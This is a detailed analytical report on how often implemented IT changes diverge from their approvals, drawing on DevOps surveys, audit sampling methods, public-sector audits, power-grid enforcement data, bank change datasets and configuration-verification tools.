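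The researchers had no list of everyone who works with software, so they recruited through email lists and social media and asked people to pass the survey on. They acknowledge that this probably limited the sample to organisations already familiar with DevOps. They still quote a margin of error of 3%, which would apply to a random sample. Technology companies supplied 38% of the respondents and financial services 12%. Energy and telecommunications supplied about 3% each, or about 30 people per industry.

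The survey also cannot establish whether heavyweight approval or frequent failure came first, because it took place at a single point in time and the statistical model relies on correlations. The researchers note that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If so, the two would appear together even if the approval did some good. The researchers checked for effects of industry, company size and respondents' experience, but these are poor measures of how much damage a failure would do. Two banks of the same size may run very different systems, and the one where a failure would do more damage has better reason to set up an approval board.

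Slow approval could cause harm, according to the researchers, because it encourages teams to save up their work and release it in large batches, which are more likely to break something. They tested this explanation and found support for it in their data. The FCA's findings are consistent with it, since firms that made smaller and more frequent releases had fewer failures. But a bank cannot release a firewall upgrade in small pieces, and the firms told the FCA that changes required by regulation were also hard to break up.

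### Earlier and later surveys

The programme's researchers have reported similar findings for over a decade, though not always consistently. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014) reported that outside approval slowed delivery and did almost nothing for stability. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), based on over 9,200 responses, found that the failure rate did not correlate with any specific practice. The researchers dropped it from their measure of IT performance that year and used recovery time to measure stability.

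The 2019 report, however, cites that earlier work as having found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this would mean that more approval goes with fewer failures, the opposite of the argument, so the wording is probably a mistake. The 2019 report's opening summary also says that boards harm stability, which is a stronger claim than finding no evidence that they help.

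The most quoted version comes from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. In the passage that Johnston reproduces, they report that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and recovery but not with the failure rate, and call it "worse than having no change approval process at all". *Management Practices for Software* is a set of anonymous study notes on the book. If the notes are accurate, the bad result applied to organisations that sent every change to an outside approver, while requiring such approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. This second arrangement is closer to the one the FCA examined, in which boards reviewed major changes.

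*The New Change Management*, a blog post from the research firm Forrester, makes a similar distinction. In Forrester's survey, sending all changes to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or the failure rate, but effective change management was among the strongest correlates of availability. The post gives no sample size, and people whose systems stay up may be more inclined to rate their process as effective.

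Forrester also argues that the DevOps surveys test where approval happens, not whether to have it. That seems right for the 2019 recommendations, which keep a second person's approval but move it into the team. It is harder to reconcile with *Accelerate*, which compares outside approval with no approval.

Puppet, which sells automation software, reached a conclusion similar to the programme's in a separate survey. Its *2020 State of DevOps Report* found that the firms with the most effective change management had less rigid and much less manual approval, along with more automated testing and deployment. Because these practices tend to occur together, it is difficult to attribute the effectiveness to lighter approval in particular.

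The programme's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, is still based on the 2019 results. It would keep boards, but have them keep teams informed of each other's changes, help improve the process and decide on trade-offs between speed and business risk. The first of these roles is much like the FCA's flight control.

The programme's more recent *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) linked AI use to faster delivery, reversing the previous year's finding, but still linked it to less stable delivery. The researchers' explanation is that teams have adapted to the speed but the systems around them have not. About 5,000 people took part, and the programme's head told TechTarget that the researchers measured effects in standard deviations from the mean. The results therefore can't be used to calculate how many more changes per hundred failed. If AI helps a team produce more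 changes, its members also have more to read before approving them, and the quality of peer review depends on how carefully they read.

### What an incident rate leaves out

The FCA's 1.6% incident rate sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on how often changes diverge from their approvals. At that rate, 1,000 changes produce 16 incidents. All 16 changes may have been implemented as approved, and any of the other 984 may have diverged without causing an incident.

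The count may leave out unauthorised changes. Most of the firms recorded their changes in a central tool, and a change that an engineer makes without filing a request leaves no entry there. If that change causes an outage, the firm may record an incident with no matching change record.

The DevOps surveys have the same limitation. Respondents reported how many changes degraded the service, not how many matched the version that a reviewer had approved. The programme recommends that teams keep a system's configuration in a stored file, have a colleague approve each edit, and use software to install exactly that edit. This could make implemented changes match approved ones more often, because nobody has to retype them. But in 2019 only 13% of the firms in the FCA's review used DevOps processes for all their software, and the industry in general still relied heavily on manual work.

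To learn how often implemented changes differed from approved ones, the FCA would have had to sample changes and compare what the engineers did with the requests the approvers had read.

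## Audits that trace live changes back to approvals

Auditors routinely sample changes and read the requests behind them. Their findings depend on which list they sample from and whether they examine the live system or only the records.

### Two directions of testing

An auditor first needs a population, the full list of changes to sample from. At the bank, the easiest place to get one is the tool that tracks change requests. Suppose it holds 900 closed requests for the year. The auditor picks 25 and checks that each has an approval, test results and a plan for reversing the work. This shows whether staff documented the changes they requested, and the auditor can also inspect the firewalls to see whether anyone made those changes.

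If an engineer upgraded both firewalls without filing a request, the upgrade won't be on the list, so the auditor could read all 900 requests and still miss it.

To find a change that has no matching request, the auditor has to begin with the live system. Suppose the firewalls keep their own log of configuration changes, with the time and account for each one. The auditor draws a sample from this log and looks for a request that covers each entry.

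| What happened | Sample from the tickets | Sample from the live system's log |
|---|---|---|
| Staff made a change without a request | Cannot find it | Finds it, if the log recorded the change |
| Staff closed a request without doing the work | Finds it, if the auditor checks the system | Cannot find it |
| A manager approved the request after the work | Finds it, if the dates are reliable | Finds it, if the dates are reliable |
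| An engineer did extra work during an approved change | Finds it only by comparing the work with the request | Finds it only by comparing the work with the request |

Sathyanarayanan (2023), in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, warns other auditors that a list of changes taken only from the ticketing system may not be enough. The list can omit changes that reached the live system and include tickets that never led to one. He advises auditors to work out which source most completely and accurately lists the changes that reached the live system. For a team that releases software automatically, the release tool's log is an obvious candidate.

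The IIA is less clear about where to start. In its sample audit programme, it tells auditors to select some changes and follow each from initiation to implementation, but it doesn't say where the list of changes should come from. Elsewhere in the guide, it suggests gathering reconciliations of live changes to authorised ones. It also proposes a quicker test, which is to count the changes authorised for each maintenance window and the changes actually made, then investigate any difference. However, the totals can agree by accident. If an engineer skips one of ten approved changes and makes one that nobody approved, both counts are ten.

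A log from the live system contains only the changes that the system records, and an administrator who can alter the system may also be able to alter the log. Automatic updates can add thousands of entries, which makes the few that matter hard to find.

Access rights can mislead an auditor in a similar way. Sathyanarayanan recommends checking who gained and lost access during the whole audit period, because a list of users taken on one day will omit someone who had an administrator account for a week in March. Auditors also need to check the history of settings. Many software teams have a rule that blocks an edit until a colleague reviews it, but some let engineers modify that rule. An engineer could set the number of required reviewers to zero, make an edit without review and restore the rule. An auditor who looked only at the current setting would conclude that the control had worked all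 year.

Conversely, some approved changes look unauthorised. Sathyanarayanan describes teams that approve changes by instant message at companies that delete messages after 60 to 90 days. By December there may be no trace of an approval given in March, even if a colleague reviewed the change closely before agreeing to it. The auditor has to record an exception, although only the record of the approval is missing.

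### Comparing code before and after

After finding the request for a change, someone still has to compare the system before and after the change and check every difference against the request to confirm that the change matches it.

For program code, the organisation keeps a copy of the program from before the change and another from after it. Software compares the two copies and lists every added, removed or altered line. A reviewer then asks which part of the request explains each line.

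Take an invented request to raise the daily meal allowance in an expenses system from $36 to $40. The comparison shows two altered lines:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Meal allowance = 36 | Meal allowance = 40 |
| Hold payments over 10,000 for review | Hold payments over 50,000 for review |

The request covers the first line, but nobody approved the second. An employee who tested the new version by entering a business trip would see $40, as expected, and sign off on it. The second change would show up only when someone submitted a payment between $10,000 and $50,000 and noticed that the system had let it through.

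The same method works for firewalls, which can export their configuration as a file. In the earlier example, it would have exposed the rule that the engineer deleted during an approved upgrade.

The reviewer must be able to read the code and should not be the person who wrote it, though a small team may have nobody else who can read it. Comparing the copies before installation can keep a bad edit off the live system, but the developer might then install a different version. To rule this out, the "after" copy has to be the version that is running.

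### Florida's accounting system

The Florida Auditor General's *Florida Accounting Information Resource Subsystem (FLAIR) and Selected Information Technology General Controls* (2026, report 2026-101) shows what happens when these checks are missing. It covers changes made between July 2024 and June 2025. FLAIR, Florida's accounting system, keeps state agencies' accounts, processes the state's payments and runs its payroll. The audit also covered the Statewide Master Adjustment System (SWMA), a smaller system that supports the state's annual financial report. The Department of Financial Services is responsible for both systems.

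The department's ticketing system listed 79 changes to FLAIR for those 12 months, and the auditors examined the records for seven. Code review applied to six of them. The records for those six contained no evidence of a review and no copies of the code from before and after the change. The auditors do not explain why the seventh was exempt, but it may not have altered any code.

Managers replied that an analyst had completed a checklist documenting a functional review of the changes, which checks what the program does. They said the developer and the analyst could agree that a detailed reading of the code was unnecessary. This gave the developer a say in whether anyone else would read the code. A functional review of the expenses system would probably have confirmed the $40 allowance and missed the new limit on large payments.

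At SWMA, the department had no process for reviewing code because only one developer knew how to do it, and that developer also wrote the changes. It also had no reconciliation process to ensure that staff had authorised, tested and approved every change that reached the live system.

According to the auditors, managers "mistakenly believed" that users' post-implementation reviews would detect unauthorised code. Users check whether they got what they asked for, and nobody asked for an unauthorised change, so it may not prompt a review at all. A user reviewing a different change could also miss it, because the altered code might run only at the end of the financial year.

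Managers also thought SWMA needed less control because it is mostly a utility for moving batches of data in and out of FLAIR. That is a reasonable argument for spending less on controls for it than for the payroll. But a faulty batch could still put wrong figures into the accounts, and matching about nine changes a year to their tickets would take little time.

Even that number is uncertain. In their findings, the auditors say they examined two of nine SWMA changes, but when describing their methods they say two of seven SWMA tickets. One ticket may have covered several changes, two changes may have had no ticket, or one of the numbers may be a typing error. Reconciling the changes with the tickets would have shown which explanation was correct.

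The auditors found missing reviews and missing evidence, but they do not report any unauthorised change or any difference between the approved and installed code. They took their sample from the ticketing system, so it could not have included an unticketed change, and they do not describe comparing code themselves. The department may have implemented all 79 FLAIR changes exactly as approved, or an employee may have added unapproved code to several of them.

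Managers accepted the finding and set 30 June 2026 as the deadline for fixing it. They promised code reviews for both systems and said they would keep copies of the code from before and after each change. They agreed with the recommendation to reconcile SWMA changes, but the steps they listed do not include a reconciliation. They also did not say who would review the work of the only developer who understands SWMA. The state may be reluctant to train a second person on FLAIR because it plans to replace it with a new system, whose launch it has postponed from July 2026 to January 2027.

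### What seven clean changes would show

Even if the Florida auditors had compared the code for all seven FLAIR changes with the requests and found that every one matched, that result would rule out little.

If a share *p* of all changes diverge from their approvals, each change that an auditor draws at random has a probability of 1 − *p* of matching its approval. The probability that all *n* changes in a sample match is therefore (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 10% of changes diverged, an auditor who drew seven would find no divergence 48% of the time.

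The highest rate that is still plausible is the value of *p* at which this probability equals 5%, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For seven changes, that is about 35%. If 35% of all changes diverged, an auditor would still draw seven clean ones about one time in 20, so seven clean changes exclude rates above 35% with 95% confidence.

| Changes examined, all clean | Highest rate not excluded at 95% confidence |
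|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

This is only an illustration, because the Florida Auditor General states that the sample was not meant for statistical projection, and auditors often pick changes that look risky or important instead of drawing them at random. Since FLAIR had only 79 changes, a random sample would also give a slightly tighter bound than the formula suggests. If seven randomly chosen changes were all clean, up to 26 of the 79 (33%) could still plausibly be divergent. To rule out a rate of 5% or more, which here means at least four changes, the auditors would have to examine 41 changes, over half the total, and find no divergence.

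The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every divergence. If a reviewer spots only half of them, 59 clean results rule out a rate of 10% or more, instead of 5% or more. Whatever the sample size, the result applies only to the changes on the list, so if the list came from the ticketing system, *p* is the rate among changes with tickets.

Small samples are much better at showing that a control is broken. All six applicable FLAIR tickets lacked evidence of a code review. If only half of such tickets lacked it, the chance of drawing six in a row without it would be one in 64. With a random sample, the auditors could have said with 95% confidence that at least 61% of applicable tickets lacked that evidence. Auditors can work with so few items partly because they usually want to know whether staff perform a check reliably, and a handful of failures is enough to show that they don't.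 Estimating how often changes diverge from their approvals requires a much larger sample.

The number of comparisons needed is manageable, however, because the sample size depends very little on how many changes there are when the population is large. If 299 comparisons found no discrepancies, they would exclude a discrepancy rate of 1%, both for a firm with 10,000 changes and for the million or so in the FCA's data. At an hour for each comparison, one person could do this in less than eight weeks. It would be harder to find requests detailed enough to compare and reliable copies of the systems from before and after each change.

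### Two federal audits

The inspector general of the US Postal Service used a much larger sample in *Software Change Management for Engineering Systems* (2016), which covers the more than 80 applications that the engineering department maintains. The auditors randomly selected 190 of the 1,328 change requests that the tracking tool held between 1 January and 16 December 2015. They concluded that staff had not properly managed 67 of the 190, or 35%.

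Someone in search of a divergence rate might be tempted to quote that 35%, but most of it has nothing to do with changes to live systems:

| Problem | Requests out of 190 | What it implies about live systems |
|---|---|---|
| The request bypassed the required approval | 7 | Staff may have made a change without proper approval |
| Managers had not made a decision | 32 | Probably no change yet |
| Managers had approved the request, but staff had not implemented it, and it was over three years old | 28 | No change yet |

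The 60 requests in the last two rows are a backlog, so they have no implemented changes to compare with approved ones. The oldest approved request had been open for eight years.

The seven requests that bypassed approval are more relevant. They make up 3.7% of the sample, which the auditors drew at random, so a reasonable projection to all 1,328 requests is about 49, with a plausible range of roughly 25 to 100. But the Postal Service had no guidance on when managers could skip the approval process, so some of the seven may have been deliberate decisions by people who thought they were entitled to make them. All seven also had a ticket, and skipping approval doesn't show that an engineer did something other than what the ticket described.

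The auditors also found that managers had not done a risk assessment for any of the 190 requests, because they had prioritized other work, such as deploying mail-processing machines. Approvers therefore lacked information they should have had. This is more serious than a missing signature, but it doesn't show what the engineers did afterwards.

Another weakness was that the administrator had failed to remove 107 of the tracking tool's 391 user accounts after a year without use. USPS OIG warns that inappropriate access could compromise the data in the tool. If someone could use an abandoned account to edit a request, an auditor could not safely rely on that request as evidence of approval.

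USPS OIG mentions unauthorised changes as a risk, but does not report finding any on a live system. The sample came from the tracking tool, so it could not have contained a change without a ticket.

The US State Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) also focused on the documents that approvers see when it recommended minimum testing standards for change requests. Staff were to test each change before submitting the request and attach the results, and someone with technical knowledge was to review them. OIG has since closed the recommendation as implemented. The new guidance should give approvers better evidence, but the recommendation doesn't require anyone to check that staff installed the version they had tested.

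### Enforcement figures for the power grid

CIP-010, the power grid standard for configuration changes, requires some operators to search live systems for unauthorised changes every 35 days. Operators also report their own violations. In principle, this should produce evidence that audits based on tickets cannot.

NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025) reports 863 possible violations across all NERC standards in the first half of 2025, about the same as a year earlier. CIP-010 was one of the three critical infrastructure protection standards with the most reported violations. The companies' own detective controls identified nearly 80% of all reported violations. Fewer than 10% of the cases regulators processed in those six months posed a moderate or serious risk.

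RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports more than 800 violations of five critical infrastructure standards in 2025, compared with 89 for the most-reported operations and planning standard. CIP-010 probably accounts for a good part of the 800, given its rank in the first half of the year. *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), from the western regional body WECC, covers the period up to 1 May 2026 and again lists CIP-010 among the most-reported standards. Companies in that region reported 50% more violations of the critical infrastructure standards than four years earlier, with notable increases in patching and physical security.

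Self-reports can increase without changes on the grid going wrong more often. WECC cautions that the number of self-reports also depends on how good companies' internal controls are and on when new versions of the standards take effect. A utility that never checks its firewalls will have very little to report, and NERC treats a high volume of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at detecting problems.

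Senk (2018), in *Enforcement Update and Observations*, made the same argument about an earlier increase. She was managing counsel for enforcement at ReliabilityFirst, where over half of the violations received that year concerned either patching or CIP-010. Both involve constant work on thousands of devices, so she expected many violations, particularly at large companies. Some could even indicate a healthy programme, if the company found and corrected them quickly. But she added that companies with serious deficiencies also tended to struggle with both. A high count can therefore occur when control of changes is very good or very bad. In many of the cases, the groups responsible for the same equipment had failed to communicate.

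Counts of CIP-010 violations also combine different kinds of failure. A utility violates version 4 of the standard if it makes an approved change correctly but updates its baseline on day 31. It also violates the standard if an engineer makes a change that nobody authorised. Each counts as one violation, although the first is only a late record and the second is a divergence from what was approved.

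The label "unauthorised" can be misleading, as in an older case under CIP-003-1, which contained the requirement for change control before CIP-010 existed. According to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, a company reported that staff had installed seven antivirus updates without the senior manager's authorisation. The owner of the affected equipment had approved all seven beforehand, and the senior manager approved them shortly after installation. Regulators decided that the violation had not posed a serious threat to the grid. The company then changed its procedure so that antivirus updates no longer needed the senior manager's approval.

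Staff had broken the procedure seven times, and an auditor would have been right to record these breaches. But the case contains no evidence that any of the updates were wrong or badly installed. The same work would have been fully authorised under the revised procedure.

Calculating a divergence rate from the enforcement figures would require the number of cases in which the system differed from the approval and the total number of changes operators made. The published totals include neither number. The US energy regulator's own auditors may come closer to such a rate, since they examine individual companies. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*, the regulator's staff reported in October 2025 that most of the companies audited that year had adequate security processes, though some potential violations remained.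 The underlying audits are not public.

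## Change records and automated comparison in running systems

Auditors compare a few dozen changes by hand, while software can go through every change an organisation has recorded, as researchers have done with the records of two Dutch banks. Those records contain a lot about when engineers worked but very little about what they did.

### Rabobank's 18,000 changes

In 2014 Rabobank released the records of 18,000 changes, whose tickets staff had closed between October 2013 and March 2014, for a data-analysis contest. The contest page, International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence's *Fourth International Business Process Intelligence Challenge (BPIC'14)* (2014), lists the bank's questions, which were about how changes affected the workload of its service desk and IT operations. The bank did not ask whether engineers had made the changes as approved, though contestants could investigate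 any other question.

Each record gives the system affected, the type of change, the risk level, whether the change was an emergency, whether it needed approval from the change advisory board, and the planned and actual times. Thaler, Knoch and colleagues (2014) point out in *ITIL Process and Impact Analysis at Rabobank ICT* that the data lack details of what anyone did in a particular change. The records also have no field for whether the board gave its approval. Contestants could compare planned and actual times, but nobody could use these data to test whether the work matched the request.

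About 98% of the changes did not need the board's approval. All 374 that did were releases, though about three quarters of releases did not need it either. Even in the highest risk category, 24 of the 49 changes did not need the board's approval. Most of the other changes had types such as "standard change" or "standard activity", so someone had presumably authorised them in advance. Thaler and colleagues write that only releases meet ITIL's definition of a standard change. That seems backwards, because only releases ever needed the board's approval.

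Changes that needed the board's approval took an average of 65 days from the opening of the record to the start of work, compared with 12 days for all changes. A colleague could easily alter the same system in 65 days, although the data don't show how much of that time came after approval.

### Planned and actual times

Thaler and colleagues found that 66% of changes started before the planned time, 22% exactly on time and 12% late. Van den Spiegel, Dieltjens and colleagues from the consulting firm KPMG found in *BPI Challenge 2014* (2014) that the average change started 49 hours late and finished 20 hours early.

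These results can both be true. If 66 out of 100 changes start an hour early and 12 start 17 days late, the average start is about two days late. Brandão, Lopes and Richetti (2014), in *BPIC 2014*, report the same averages as the KPMG team. They also report a standard deviation of 37 days for the start, so a few extreme values probably skewed the average.

Planned slots were also much longer than the work. Arias, Arriagada and colleagues (2014), in *Rabobank*, found a median planned time of 22.5 hours and a median actual time of 57 minutes. The means were 4.3 days and 33 hours, so the work took about a third of the total time set aside for it. Releases kept closer to the plan towards 2014, but standard types of change did not clearly improve. Van den Spiegel and colleagues write that planners allowed 30% more time than the work needed, which doesn't fit the other figures. Perhaps they meant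 that the work took about 30% of the planned time.

Whether an early start is a divergence depends on what the approvers agreed to. The IRS policy allows changes only in approved time windows, so starting a routine change early would break it. Thaler and colleagues call the early changes "in time" but add that ideally every change would start exactly when planned. If the planned start at Rabobank was a condition of the approval rather than just an estimate, as many as two thirds of the changes diverged from it.

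### Times that cannot be right

Software logged when staff opened and closed each record, but Van den Spiegel and colleagues note that staff entered the actual start and end times of the change by hand. Some of these entries are impossible. The data end in March 2014, but the latest "actual" end is 21 March 2021, which Thaler and colleagues call an error.

Brandão and colleagues found twelve rows with an actual end later than May 2014. The table has more rows than changes because one change can affect several systems. One change was planned for 4 December 2013 but has an actual date of 4 December 2014, probably because someone typed the wrong year. Another has 4 February 2015 as both its planned and its actual end, which is more troubling because whoever closed the ticket may have copied the planned date into the actual end field. If staff did that often, some of the 22% of changes recorded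 as starting exactly on time have start times copied from the plan.

The recorded durations also look doubtful. More than a third of the changes have identical actual start and end times, and another 13% are recorded as lasting exactly one minute. Some of these may have been quick automated edits, but it is hard to believe that half of a bank's changes take a minute or less. For 63 changes, the recorded start of work is later than the closing of the record.

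About 7% of the changes have no actual start or end time. Thaler and colleagues count them as outstanding in one place and as rejected in another. Buhler, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2014), in the winning entry, *Service Desk and Incident Impact Patterns Following ITIL Change Implementation*, used the planned time wherever the actual time was missing. Cacciola, Conforti and Nguyen (2014), in *Rabobank*, discarded cases with missing or future times as unreliable. Filling the gaps with planned times is defensible in a study of service desk workload, but it would be a serious mistake in a study of divergence, because it would make those changes appear to have gone exactly to plan.

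### ING's 175,000 tickets

*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger and more recent set of records, 175,000 change tickets at ING from November 2022 to October 2023. It counted a change as the cause of an incident if staff had named it as the cause in the incident's record, and considered only incidents in the top two of five priority levels. About 2.4% of the changes, around 4,000, had caused at least one such incident.

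ING's figure is higher than the 1.6% in the FCA's data, even though it leaves out minor incidents. But both figures depend on how diligently staff link incidents to changes, so the difference may reflect better record-keeping at ING. At Rabobank, only 1.1% of changes were linked to an incident, and according to Buhler and colleagues, technicians recorded a link only when the connection was obvious.

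Kapel and colleagues wanted to predict which changes would cause an incident, so that engineers and approvers could look at those more closely. ING already used a set of rules to score the risk of each planned change from 0 to 100, and treated scores of 60 or more as high-risk. The researchers compared these rules with three machine-learning models, each of which combines many small decision trees. They trained the models on eight months of tickets, used the next two months to choose the score at which each model would flag a change, and tested them on the last two. They also tried adding data on each team's past performance to one model, LightGBM.

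| Method | Flagged changes that caused an incident | AUC | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 4% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| HGBC | 2% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | 5% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| LightGBM | 2% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| LightGBM with team data | 4% | 0.60 | 0.93 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen change that caused an incident than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, so ING's existing rules were barely better than chance.

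The researchers prefer LightGBM because of its weighted recall, but that measure is easy to misread. Recall normally means the share of incident-causing changes that a model catches. Weighted recall averages this over both groups of changes, in proportion to their size. If *n*₁ changes caused an incident and *n*₀ did not, and the model classifies *c*₁ and *c*₀ of them correctly, then with *N* changes in total:

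weighted recall = (*n*₁/*N*)(*c*₁/*n*₁) + (*n*₀/*N*)(*c*₀/*n*₀) = (*c*₁ + *c*₀)/*N*

This is the share of all changes that the model classifies correctly. If 2.4% of changes cause an incident, a model that flagged no changes would score 0.976. Kapel and colleagues also give changes that caused incidents three to five times as much weight as harmless ones. If those weights apply here, that model would still score between 0.89 and 0.93, about the same as LightGBM. The high scores therefore don't show that LightGBM catches most of the changes that cause incidents. XGBoost's AUC of 0.71 is better evidence that tickets contain some information that helps predict incidents.

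The text of the ticket influenced LightGBM most, followed by the system that the change affected. But the text describes the planned change, so it would not mention a firewall rule that an engineer deleted during an upgrade. ING's staff close each ticket as successful, successful with problems, failed or cancelled, and a change that worked but departed from the request could be closed as "successful".

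For 23.1% of the changes, Kapel and colleagues had records from ING's software release system, including whether the product owner had approved the release and whether a colleague had reviewed the code. They used these records to summarise each team's performance, but did not report how many releases lacked an approval.

### Matching detected changes to requests

Like an auditor looking for changes without tickets, reconciliation software starts from the live system. It can run continuously, and ServiceNow's *Unauthorized change request* (2026) documents one version of the procedure:

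1. The software scans the machines and finds that a recorded property, such as a version number, has a new value.
2. It discards differences that are probably not real, such as the same name in capital letters. A nightly job looks for patterns in past data to identify these. The software skips this step if the machine has an active change request.
3. It checks whether the organisation monitors this class of machine and whether it has recently flagged the same one. If it has, it stops there.
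4. It looks for a change request that is associated with the machine and meets a condition in the settings. An organisation might require, for example, that the request is open and that its planned window includes the time of the change.
5. If there is no such request, it flags the change as unauthorised.

ServiceNow can then open an emergency change request that lists the altered properties, and email the people responsible for the machine so that they can approve or reject the request. This last step is off by default and applies only to machines that belong to a mapped business application, so it probably wouldn't cover a forgotten server.

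The pause in step 3 keeps people from receiving too many emails, but an engineer who makes two unauthorised changes to a machine in quick succession may be asked about only the first.

A change manager can remove the "unauthorised" label by clearing a box and giving a reason, which turns the request into an ordinary emergency change. If the manager keeps the label and approves the request, it skips the scheduling and implementation stages and goes straight to review, because the work is already done. Anyone counting unauthorised changes at the end of the year therefore needs to know how many requests originally had the label.

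Like the search that CIP-010 requires, the procedure starts only from detected changes. If an engineer closes a ticket without doing the work, step 1 finds no new value, so the procedure does not reveal that the change is missing.

### Tickets created after the change

BMC, another maker of such software, offers a simpler way to deal with a network change that has no ticket. According to BMC's *Identifying ad hoc network changes*, an operator selects the change from a list and clicks "Reconcile". The software then creates a ticket, marks its timing as "Latent" and closes it immediately, without requiring approval. This works for changes that engineers made through BMC's network tool and for changes made elsewhere that the tool detected when it next backed up the device.

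BMC presents this as a way to enforce "continuous compliance to the change process" while accepting that engineers sometimes make one-off changes without approval. The ticket makes the change visible, which is better than having no record, but it is not an approval. An auditor who checked only that every change had a closed ticket would not notice that the approval was missing.

If operators reconcile every change that lacks a ticket, a more careful auditor could count the "Latent" tickets to estimate how many network changes were made without prior approval. A company that uses this feature could produce that count in a few minutes.

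### A worked example with 100 changes

Suppose a bank scans its machines for a month and detects 100 changes. Its software accepts a change if a request was open for that machine at the time.

| What happened | Changes | Request open for that machine and time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change matched its request | 80 | Yes | Accepted |
| The engineer did something different from the request, or something extra | 8 | Yes | Accepted |
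| Nobody requested the change, but a request for other work on the machine was open | 2 | Yes | Accepted |
| Nobody requested the change, and no other request was open | 5 | No | Flagged |
| The change matched its request, but the engineer made it before the planned window | 5 | No | Flagged |

The software flags ten changes. A manager investigates, finds that five were approved but made early, and reports the other five as unauthorised. An audit of the tickets could not have found any of those five.

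Engineers did unapproved work in 15 of the 100 changes, and the software accepted ten of those. One of the ten might be the firewall upgrade in which the engineer also deleted an old rule. The software would have accepted it because it checked only that a request was open for that firewall on that night. If the bank now creates tickets for the other five, which were unauthorised, all 100 changes will have a ticket, but the ten will still include unapproved work.

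The time condition is hard to get right. If the bank's engineers started two thirds of their changes early, as Rabobank's apparently did, a strict window would flag most of the approved changes. The bank would probably widen the window or drop the condition, and more unauthorised changes would then coincide with an open request by chance. In the extreme case, if a blanket request covered a router for a whole quarter, the software would accept every change made to that router during that time.

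Automated comparison has problems too, because the software will flag an altered setting on a server that the change request doesn't mention, even if the alteration was an expected part of the approved work. Buhler and colleagues looked at 868 incidents at Rabobank that staff had explicitly linked to a change. The system that staff identified as the cause of the incident matched the one named in the change in only 18% of cases. The other 82% of records weren't necessarily wrong, since a change to one system can cause trouble in another, but the result suggests that the system named on a request is often a poor guide to everything the work will affect.

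### Comparing configurations

To catch the eight changes that differed from their requests, the software would need a description of each machine's intended state after the change. Facebook built a system, Robotron, that holds this information for its network (Sung, Tie and colleagues, 2016). Engineers specify the network they want, and Robotron translates that design into a detailed configuration for each device and installs it. It then monitors the devices for departures from the intended state, partly by comparing each device's running configuration with the one it generated. Facebook had used Robotron since 2008, and by 2016 the system managed tens of thousands of network devices.

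If the bank managed its firewalls this way, the deleted rule would be in the intended configuration but missing from the running one, and the comparison would show this regardless of which requests were open. In the example, it could detect all 15 changes with unapproved content, provided that they altered the configuration and that only approved edits had reached the design. It would not detect the five early changes, because it compares settings and not times.

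The bank would have to decide when to update the intended configuration. If it updated it on the day of approval, the firewall would appear wrong until the night of the upgrade. If it waited until after the upgrade, every approved change would briefly look unauthorised. Robotron largely avoids this problem because the same software generates and installs the configuration.

Engineers may still need to type an urgent fix directly into a device. Afterwards, someone has to either restore the generated configuration, which could undo the fix, or add the fix to the design. Adding it to the design carries the same risk as updating a baseline to match the live system.

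A match between the running and intended configurations doesn't prove that anyone approved them. Suppose an engineer removes an old firewall rule from the design, and a manager approves the request after reading only the words "upgrade to 11.1". The software generates a configuration without the rule and installs it correctly. The two configurations match, but both differ from what the manager expected. To prevent this, the manager would have to read the edit to the design as well as the request.

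### Comparing what a network does

In a large network, changing one line of a router's configuration can redirect traffic on the other side of the world. A manager could read and approve that change without realising what it would do.

*Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents Rela, a tool that checks a change by comparing the network's behaviour before and after it. Rela uses two snapshots of the paths that traffic can follow, one from each state. The engineer specifies which traffic should move and where, and that everything else must stay the same. Rela converts the specification and both snapshots into finite-state machines, which are simple mathematical models that can represent sets of paths. It then uses standard methods for comparing such machines to check whether the snapshots differ exactly as the engineer specified.

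Suppose the bank wants to move its payment traffic from an old line to a new one, but the engineer's edit covers too wide a range of addresses and moves the branches' telephone calls as well. Payments go through, the calls still connect and every ordinary test passes. Rela would report that the calls had moved, because the specification required all other traffic to stay where it was. A check that looked only at the network after the change would need a list of every path that was supposed to stay the same, which would be too long to write for a large network.

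The researchers tried Rela on complex changes to a global network with over 1,000 routers. For 93% of the changes, the specification needed fewer than ten terms, and Rela checked 80% of the changes within 20 minutes. Such short specifications suggest that a request precise enough to compare with the implemented change need not take too long to write, at least for changes to the routes that traffic takes. The results don't measure how often engineers depart from approved changes.

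Rela's second snapshot can come from a simulation or from the live network. If it comes from a simulation, the check can run before approval and stop a bad plan. Only a snapshot of the live network can show that an engineer entered something different from the approved plan, so an organization that wanted to catch both problems would have to run the check twice.

Neither method transfers easily to other kinds of change. A software upgrade may replace thousands of files by design, and the change request usually specifies only the new version. Someone would have to define what the upgrade should and shouldn't change, perhaps with a list of the files the vendor supplies and the settings that should survive, before software could check that nothing else had changed.

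## Incident investigations where the work departed from the approved change

After a serious outage, investigators often interview the engineers and read the logs to compare the intended change with what the engineers did. Often nobody made this comparison at the time. Investigations at a trading firm, a software company and a bank have produced accounts detailed enough to follow step by step.

### Knight Capital: seven servers out of eight

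Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had to change its software to take part. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, described what happened next in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

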